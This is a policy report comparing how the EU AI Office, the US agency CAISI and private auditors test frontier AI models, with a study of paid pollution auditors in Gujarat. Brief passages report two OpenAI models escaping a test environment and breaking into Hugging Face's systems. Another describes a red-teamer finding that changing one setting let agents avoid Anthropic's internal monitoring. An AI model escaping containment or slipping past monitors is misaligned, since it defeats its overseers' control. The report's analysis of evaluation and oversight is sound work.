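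In one of those incidents, in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Better tests would not fix that weakness. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the models, so the Office needed prompt notice from the company more than it needed a test of its own.

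### The six lots

The Office split its tender into six lots, and organisations could bid for each separately. The lot values below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post by an adviser on EU procurement. They add up to €9,080,000, the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A later listing, licitatia.ro's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* (2025), gives €9.33 million, so the final values may differ slightly. The European Commission's contract notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, doesn't name the winners, so the last column relies on the contractors' own announcements.

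| Lot | What it covers | Value | Announced contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | Consortium under FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| 3 | Loss of control: models that deceive people or that people can't control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
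| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination or threats to free speech | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | – |

The contractors for the five risk lots have similar tasks. They first hold workshops with AI Office staff to work out how a model could lead to harm, describe specific scenarios and set thresholds. They then build new tests, which stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a reference procedure and a reporting template, so that different people can assess a model in the same way.

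Throughout the contract, the contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques, and carry out complex evaluations on request. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

The thresholds may be the most valuable item on this list. AISI relied on OpenAI's thresholds for Zero Energy. If the workshops go well, the Office will have formed its own view of how much capability is too much before a particular company's release depends on the answer.

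Lot 6 pays for software, cloud support and a method for running complex tests on agents, which makes it the EU's counterpart to Britain's Inspect. A shared platform matters more to a body that buys its tests than to one that builds them. Without a shared platform, the Office could end up with five sets of tests on five different systems, each familiar mainly to the contractor who supplied it.

The sociotechnical lot shows how a contractor can become part of a regulator's regular work. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the Act. The firm's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) describes the tests and "technical compliance toolkit" it is now developing to support enforcement. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the group Algorithm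 Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. A firm that knows the Code well can start quickly, but it may be slow to notice risks the Code left out.

### The consortium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Lot 1 is the best documented of the contracts. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes the consortium's three main members: FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and red-teaming; SecureBio, which assesses biological threats; and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. Of the three subcontractors, GovAI contributes threat modelling, Nemesys Insights provides expertise on CBRN threats, and Equistamp does the engineering for evaluations.

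These specialities suggest how the contractors might divide the work on a biological test. GovAI and Nemesys Insights would help describe who might attempt an attack and which steps they would fail at without help. SecureBio would write tasks about those steps and give them to human experts to find out what a good score is. Equistamp would turn the tasks into software that runs the same way each time. FAR.AI would try to get past the safeguards meant to stop a model from answering. The Office would then have to compare the result with the threshold from the workshops and decide what to do.

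No single member could easily do all of this, and a public body would struggle to recruit such a range of people for one risk. But the budget of €1.8 million over three years is small. Split equally, it would give each of the six organisations about €100,000 a year. That might pay for one specialist each, but not for many large uplift studies, which need human volunteers and experts to supervise them.

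SecureBio (2026) lists four tasks of its own. It will supply its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also check quality and measure how human experts perform, and build infrastructure for running the biological tests consistently. The Office can use the existing tests early on, but they can't be as secret as tests written only for the Commission. SecureBio will also be checking the quality of work it had a large part in. It has good reason to want good tests, but people tend to miss their own mistakes, and a second biology group would be better placed to find them.

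This is SecureBio's second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI, the American testing body. The EU benefits from what SecureBio learned on the first, and similar methods should make it easier to compare European and American results. However, if SecureBio has misjudged which laboratory skills matter most to an attacker, both governments' tests will contain the same mistake. Working for two governments also limits how private each test can be, because even if SecureBio keeps the questions separate, its writers bring what they learned from writing one test to the other.

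### Whether the Office can check what it buys

The unit with the evaluation powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is not much larger than AISI's team of technical researchers in May 2024, and far below the hundreds that Stein and colleagues estimated for a jurisdiction the size of the United States. The unit has to cover five risk areas, deal with developers and manage contractors.

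Some of the Office's staff have the expertise to question a contractor. In February 2026, *Science* published a paper about how much testing is enough and how to learn about risks without overburdening developers. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) presents it as joint work by the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and names nine authors from the Office and two from the Centre. Writing about evaluation is different from running a biological or cyber test, but people who can write such a paper should at least be able to recognise a badly designed test.

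The AI Office may hire more staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 contract posts during 2027, across the AI Safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. Technology specialists would develop tools and benchmarks and carry out evaluations, so the Office evidently plans to do some of this work in-house. But the 40 posts also include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and the call doesn't specify how many are technical. The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

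The AI Office's employment terms could put off good candidates. Applicants must be EU citizens and pass a selection test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six years. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that a shortage of money and the loss of experts to better-paying technology companies would hamper enforcement by the member states. The AI Office recruits in the same market.

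The Office's present staff can probably specify what it wants. The tender divides the risks sensibly, asks for thresholds as well as tests, and puts Office staff in the workshops where contractors make the important choices. Checking the finished work will be harder, because one or two people may have to judge everything a consortium of specialists delivers on a subject. The Office could make this easier by asking for the record of each trial run as well as the scores, and by having one contractor review another's tests.

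A competent engineer with the code, the answer key and the Lot 6 software could rerun an automated benchmark on a new model. Red-teaming, however, depends on the skill of particular people, and an uplift study needs new participants each time. The contractors supply both as services on request, so the Office would need outside help to repeat them even if it owned all the code.

### Who counts as independent

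The Office deals with experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model, evaluators whom developers hire, and contractors who build tests under the tender. The rules on independence differ among these three groups of outsiders.

Under the July 2026 regulation, the Commission has to consider whether an appointed expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It also has to consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, including developers whose models are not under test. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. The regulation does not ban experts who have ties to developers. In a field with so few specialists, a ban might exclude the people who know the most.

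A developer can object to an expert, either to expose a real conflict of interest or to get rid of a demanding tester. To guard against abuse, the regulation allows the Commission to end an appointment because of a developer's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

The rules are less settled for evaluators whom developers hire under the Code of Practice. In June 2026 the Office invited experts to an online workshop, provisionally on 15 July, about how independent these evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for people with experience of high-quality evaluations or a record of influential work on how to govern them. Asking for such experience makes sense, but many people who have it work for organisations that the new requirements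 would affect. The workshop did not cover the Commission's own experts, who are covered by the regulation that the Commission adopted on 20 July. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from July, the Commission promises to propose criteria for the evaluators whom developers hire.

These criteria matter to the Office even when it has no part in the test. The Code requires developers to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to pass any resulting reports to the Office. So some of the Office's information about a model will come from testers the developer chose. If those testers have low standards, the Office could receive many reports on a model and still know little about its dangers.

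The clearest of these rules may not cover the contractors who build tests for the Office. The regulation applies to experts who "carry out evaluations" on the Commission's behalf, and it isn't obvious that this includes a firm that only designs them. Yet a designer who also works for an AI developer could do as much damage as a tester who does, by choosing tasks that are too easy or setting a threshold too high. The contract notice contains no conflict-of-interest clause and no limit on work for AI companies. Any such terms would be in the detailed specifications or the contracts.

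Neither FAR.AI's announcement nor SecureBio's mentions any work for AI developers, though such work is common among outside evaluators. The Office could manage any such ties by asking each contractor for a list of its developer clients and keeping people who work for a developer from working on the thresholds that apply to that developer. Publishing the lists would also let outsiders judge whether the precautions were adequate.

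### What contracting gains and what it may lose

The Office needed tests by August 2026, when the enforcement powers took effect. Contracting was probably the only way to get a wide range of them by then, since staff from the 2026 recruitment call will not arrive until 2027. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and Technopolis started work the following January, which left the contractors about seven months. Even so, five months passed between the bid deadline and the start of work, which is as long as it took to design, build and secure Zero Energy.

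Contracting also gives the Office access to people it could not hire. The Commission acknowledges in its action plan that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, while the Office's contract staff must be EU citizens. According to the procurement adviser's post, organisations from countries without access to EU tenders could still take part in this one as subcontractors. The adviser also complains that the usual consultancies tend to win AI contracts because they know the paperwork, whether or not they understand the subject. The adviser's firm sells help with bids, so it has an interest in making this complaint. The known results are mixed. A consultancy won the sociotechnical lot, but specialists in AI safety won the CBRN one.

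The greatest risk comes when the contracts end, in late 2028 or soon after. By then the consortium will know why it dropped certain tasks, which questions the experts disagreed about and how earlier models got round a test. Little of this would normally go into a final report. The reference procedures should preserve some of it, and Office staff who attended the workshops will remember more. But the Office's contract staff have a six-year limit, so it could lose the people who supervised a test as well as the people who built it.

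The contract notice specifies that the tests will be private to the Commission, but not who will own them. Privacy only controls who can see a test. To keep using one without the original contractor, the Office would also need the code, the scoring rules, the data from human experts and the right to change all of them. It would need that right soon, because models quickly start scoring well on new tests. A three-year contract can pay for updates, but if the Office couldn't revise a test after the contract ended, it would have to go back to the same supplier or start again.

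The Office may have few other suppliers to choose from. FAR.AI works on two of the six lots, SecureBio supplies two governments, and Technopolis helped with the Code before it began building tests for enforcing the Act. Developers will compete for the same specialists, because the Code calls for them to use outside evaluators. If a supplier came to earn much of its income from developers while the Office relied on it for tests, the Office would have reason to worry about the supplier's independence and prices.

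The Commission wants to enlarge this market. In its action plan, it promises a call for an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity, and it expects this capacity to be operating in 2027, according to *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This would give the Office a supplier inside the EU and might keep expertise together after the present contracts end. But the Commission also expects the new body to help developers comply with the Act by evaluating their models and safeguards. If developers pay for that help, the body will have the same conflict of interest that the Office has to watch for in its present suppliers.

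## US federal testing of AI models

Britain could lose access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google if a foreign government ordered the companies to cut it off. The US government doesn't face that risk because all three companies are American. But its main tester, CAISI, is small and has no power over developers. In 2026, other parts of the government decided what CAISI could publish and who would judge the most sensitive results.

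The Commerce Department created CAISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). CAISI is part of NIST, an agency within the department. NIST's last annual appropriation was $1.85 billion, of which Congress set aside $10 million for CAISI, according to a letter from House members posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Adding half of a two-year government loan brings CAISI's total to about $15 million (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

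CAISI has a strong technical reputation. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. The think tank IFP argues that $15 million is too little for the tasks the administration has given CAISI, and the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could benefit from more money, FedScoop (2026) reported.

CAISI makes up part of the shortfall by borrowing experts from the rest of government. It chairs a taskforce on national security testing whose first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The taskforce had more than 10 member agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Through it, CAISI can consult nuclear weapons scientists,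 which few private evaluators could do. CAISI also buys some expertise, including biological evaluations from SecureBio.

### What the developers agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers supply versions with weakened safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

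Microsoft also agreed to develop shared datasets and procedures for testing its models, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. This gives CAISI engineering help, but CAISI would need to check that Microsoft's contributions didn't steer the tests away from weaknesses in its models.

All five agreements are voluntary. The public knows little about the terms, and later in May the department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason.

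### What CAISI builds and borrows

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows where its tests come from. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model. Apart from some older benchmarks that help it draw trends over time, CAISI used twelve tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Builder | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
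| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | CAISI, from Arizona State University material | Yes |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | CAISI | No |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | OpenAI | Yes |
| FrontierScience | Answer hard science problems | OpenAI | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | New York University | Yes |
| Three mathematics sets | Solve problems from student competitions | CAISI | Yes |
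| HijackEval | Resist malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents | CAISI | No |
| Two safeguard tests | Refuse dangerous cyber and biology requests | CAISI | No |

CAISI built eight of the twelve tests, though it adapted several of them from other people's problems. OpenAI built two, which could have favoured its own GPT-5.5, one of the models that CAISI compared with GLM-5.2. However, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on both of OpenAI's tests.

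CAISI's private tests were worth the effort because someone who had only the developer's claims and the public scores would have overrated GLM-5.2. Z.ai, the developer, had placed the model's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but by 36 points on PortBench. The two tests measure different skills, so leaked questions may not explain the whole gap.

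CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It checked the set-up by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had reported. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it. An independent tester may therefore need the developer's advice to get a fair result.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. They relied mainly on two cyber tests that CAISI had not written, ExploitBench and the British institute's simulated company network, The Last Ones. The assessment doesn't name the software used to run the tests. CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, the British framework, to test GLM-5.2, and may well have used that version again.

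ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also warned that the range is easier than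 a real network, partly because it has no active defenders.

CAISI combines scores from different tests with a method based on item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and candidate ability together. On its scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model scoring 400 points higher would solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1). The estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is less certain than those for the other models because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited the tests that the two institutes could run.

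Small differences in method can also matter. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report, compared with 24% in the joint assessment. Different settings could easily explain the gap, which doesn't affect the ranking. But if a regulator had set a threshold at 23%, the same model would have passed one test and failed the other.

CAISI doesn't sell models, but the US government has an interest in showing that American models are ahead of Chinese ones. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd praised CAISI for making that comparison publicly. Bias is less of a worry in the Kimi K3 test because a foreign government put its name to the results and anyone with the skill and computing power can run ExploitBench.

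### The June order and the August framework

The White House had begun to intervene in CAISI's work before the Kimi K3 test. In April it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it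 to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role.

A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its results within government. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

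The pause was either short or did not cover Chinese models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but cites a figure from 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed within days. Both include scores for American models, but only for comparison.

CAISI also had little say in the government's largest intervention of the summer, the June export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer reports that the president's advisers and business leaders had far more influence on the decision. The research group LawAI criticised the government for using legal powers never designed for AI and denying the company due process. The government would have found it harder to ignore CAISI's work if the law had specified which test results justify which restrictions.

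On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was ready by the order's deadline, but did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how anyone would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests, and reportedly OpenAI and Google too. No start date was public (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than five weeks later the document was still secret (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The May agreements are public in outline. For the August framework, the record shows that companies were invited to a meeting, but it does not show what any company accepted.

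CAISI evaluates models with its taskforce partners, while the NSA, the Treasury and CISA are responsible for the classified cyber tests. NIST has separately launched a platform that grades models on exclusive test data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who has the resources to develop the benchmarks. It adds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

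In practice, developers may find it hard to decline federal testing. The administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and in September it asked developers to let US agencies test new models before Britain tested them. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill requiring approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration already did.

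### Secret tests and public ones

The security case for classified tests resembles the British institute's case for confidential ones, but it is stronger because the NSA knows about weaknesses and methods of attack that it can't reveal. Criminals might also use detailed results to choose a model. According to the *Journal*, the order to stop publishing came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons.

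Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers improve their tests and help businesses learn which models are unsafe. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports went further, asking the Senate for mandatory evaluations that are transparent and independent, with safety standards set by the government.

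The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' fees. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA, so although they could catch technical errors, they might be less willing to resist political pressure.

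Secrecy can also hide ordinary delay. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. Outsiders could not use the results during that time or know that anyone was holding them back.

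Security is a much stronger reason to keep the test tasks secret than to keep the rules around them secret. An attacker seems less likely to benefit from knowing which companies take part or who receives the results than from seeing the tasks. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives scores from private tests and describes how the tests work without printing the questions. The government could do something similar for many of its cyber tests, perhaps after giving the developer time to fix any problems the tests found.

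### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two proposals in Congress would give federal testers the legal authority that CAISI lacks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like the rival FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. As of early December 2026, neither was law. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

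If models needed approval before release, the regulator's own testing capacity would matter much more. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed of a different proposal that if a developer can release its model whenever CAISI misses a deadline, the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staffing. Under a licensing system, the model would have to wait, so a shortage of testers would delay products instead. The regulator would then be under pressure to approve models quickly, and the easiest way would be to accept the developer's own results.

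Evaluators inside a company could see a model months before release, including while the company's own staff were using it. They might also have learned at once of incidents like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which EU lawmakers discovered from a blog post. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* calls independent monitors within companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026). The danger is cultural capture, since the evaluators would work with a company's engineers every day, use its computers and rely on its account of how the model works. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would a team at headquarters that could repeat their tests.

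Either law would need far more money than Congress has so far been willing to provide. In June, House members tried to raise CAISI's authorised funding towards $100 million in a separate bill, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million. That could not fund a licensing body of the size Stein and colleagues estimated, with hundreds of auditors.

A statute would make the testers harder to abolish or ignore, but would not remove them from politics. The new regulator would still belong to a department whose head the president can dismiss at will and whose main mission is to promote economic growth. The power to block releases would let a government hold back a dangerous model, but it could also use that power to punish a company it disliked, or approve a favoured company's model without proper scrutiny. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each decision would make such abuse easier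 to detect.

The White House has also turned to private testers. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

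## Private AI auditors and an experiment on who pays the auditor

If developers hire their own safety auditors, as the SI Force wants, the auditors will have a conflict of interest. Few outsiders can check an AI auditor's report, so it's hard to know how much the conflict matters. Pollution audits are easier to check because a second person can repeat the measurements. The strongest direct evidence on auditors paid by the firms they audit comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

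### How the trial changed Gujarat's audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to file an environmental audit every year. Each factory in the category that the trial covered chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit in three seasons of the year, measure pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

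The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Judging by their prices, many auditors were probably not doing full audits. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, but a full audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. At the average price, an auditor could hardly make a profit without skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave most of them only a token review.

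The trial covered 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the factory. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
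- Independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The colleges used the same methods as the auditors but had no clients to protect, because the rules barred the colleges from auditing this category of factory.

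### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of their numbers fell just below that limit. The true figures could be far higher. Among factories whose waste water received no further treatment, one standard measure of organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30.

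False reports of this kind were about 80% less common in the new system. Several audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. The trial had therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest firms.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 if the researchers cap the highest readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues connect this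 pattern to how the regulator set penalties. It kept the harshest ones for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had ignored the reports, more honest auditing might not have reduced pollution.

The trial can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of it. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take a bribe on top of a generous fee. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees could not afford to take all the readings.

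There is weaker evidence about two parts of the new system. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors were also more accurate at factories in the old system when a college had recently checked another of their clients. These comparisons were not randomised, so other causes could have contributed.

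### Who pays AI evaluators

Private AI evaluation shares some features with the old Gujarat system, although nobody has shown that its evaluators falsify results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that evaluation organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI, including those in government institutes, and that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

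Several contributors to the paper work at METR or Apollo. This makes the paper's criticisms of the field's independence more credible, because these contributors are describing their own position, but it is also a reason for caution about the paper's preference for private auditors over public ones. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to head policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. The AVERI funders that Fortune (2026) listed in January include Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers began to rely on audits. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

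Philanthropic funding removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators still depend on developers for access to the next model. That dependence can influence an AI evaluator much as repeat business influenced auditors in Gujarat.

### What evaluators can see and publish

Most evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as the lowest of three levels of access. At the middle level, evaluators can also see some of the model's internal signals and train it further on their own data. At the highest, they can inspect and change its internal states, which can reveal abilities that prompts alone would miss. At each higher level, evaluators also get more information about how the company trained,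 tested and protected the model.

Time is often just as scarce. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find the more obvious problems. They usually can't design new tests for an unfamiliar ability, or find out why a run failed and try again. Brundage and colleagues add practical problems such as tight limits on how many questions evaluators can send and companies changing the model halfway through a test. Companies also often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions.

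Each developer negotiates its own confidential contract with an evaluator, covering the scope of the work, the evaluator's access and its right to publish. Some evaluators, including METR and Irregular, publish their own accounts of particular tests. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. When an evaluator publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing worrying or had no right to report what it found.

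Some evaluators have recently had much deeper access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines arrangements in which evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. For example, the software checked only activity labeled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting could let an agent avoid monitoring.

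That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company agreed to further visits and they spent six days there. Even so, they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

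The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised ongoing access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove certain sensitive details, but the evaluator would control the rest of the text and tell readers if the removals affected its conclusions. Evaluators could also limit capture by waiting before taking a job with a developer they had assessed.

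### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely heavily on what employees tell them. An auditor in Gujarat could measure a factory's wastewater without asking its engineers anything, but an AI evaluator may not know which system to examine until an employee explains it.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely employees can talk to evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links them to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

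ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

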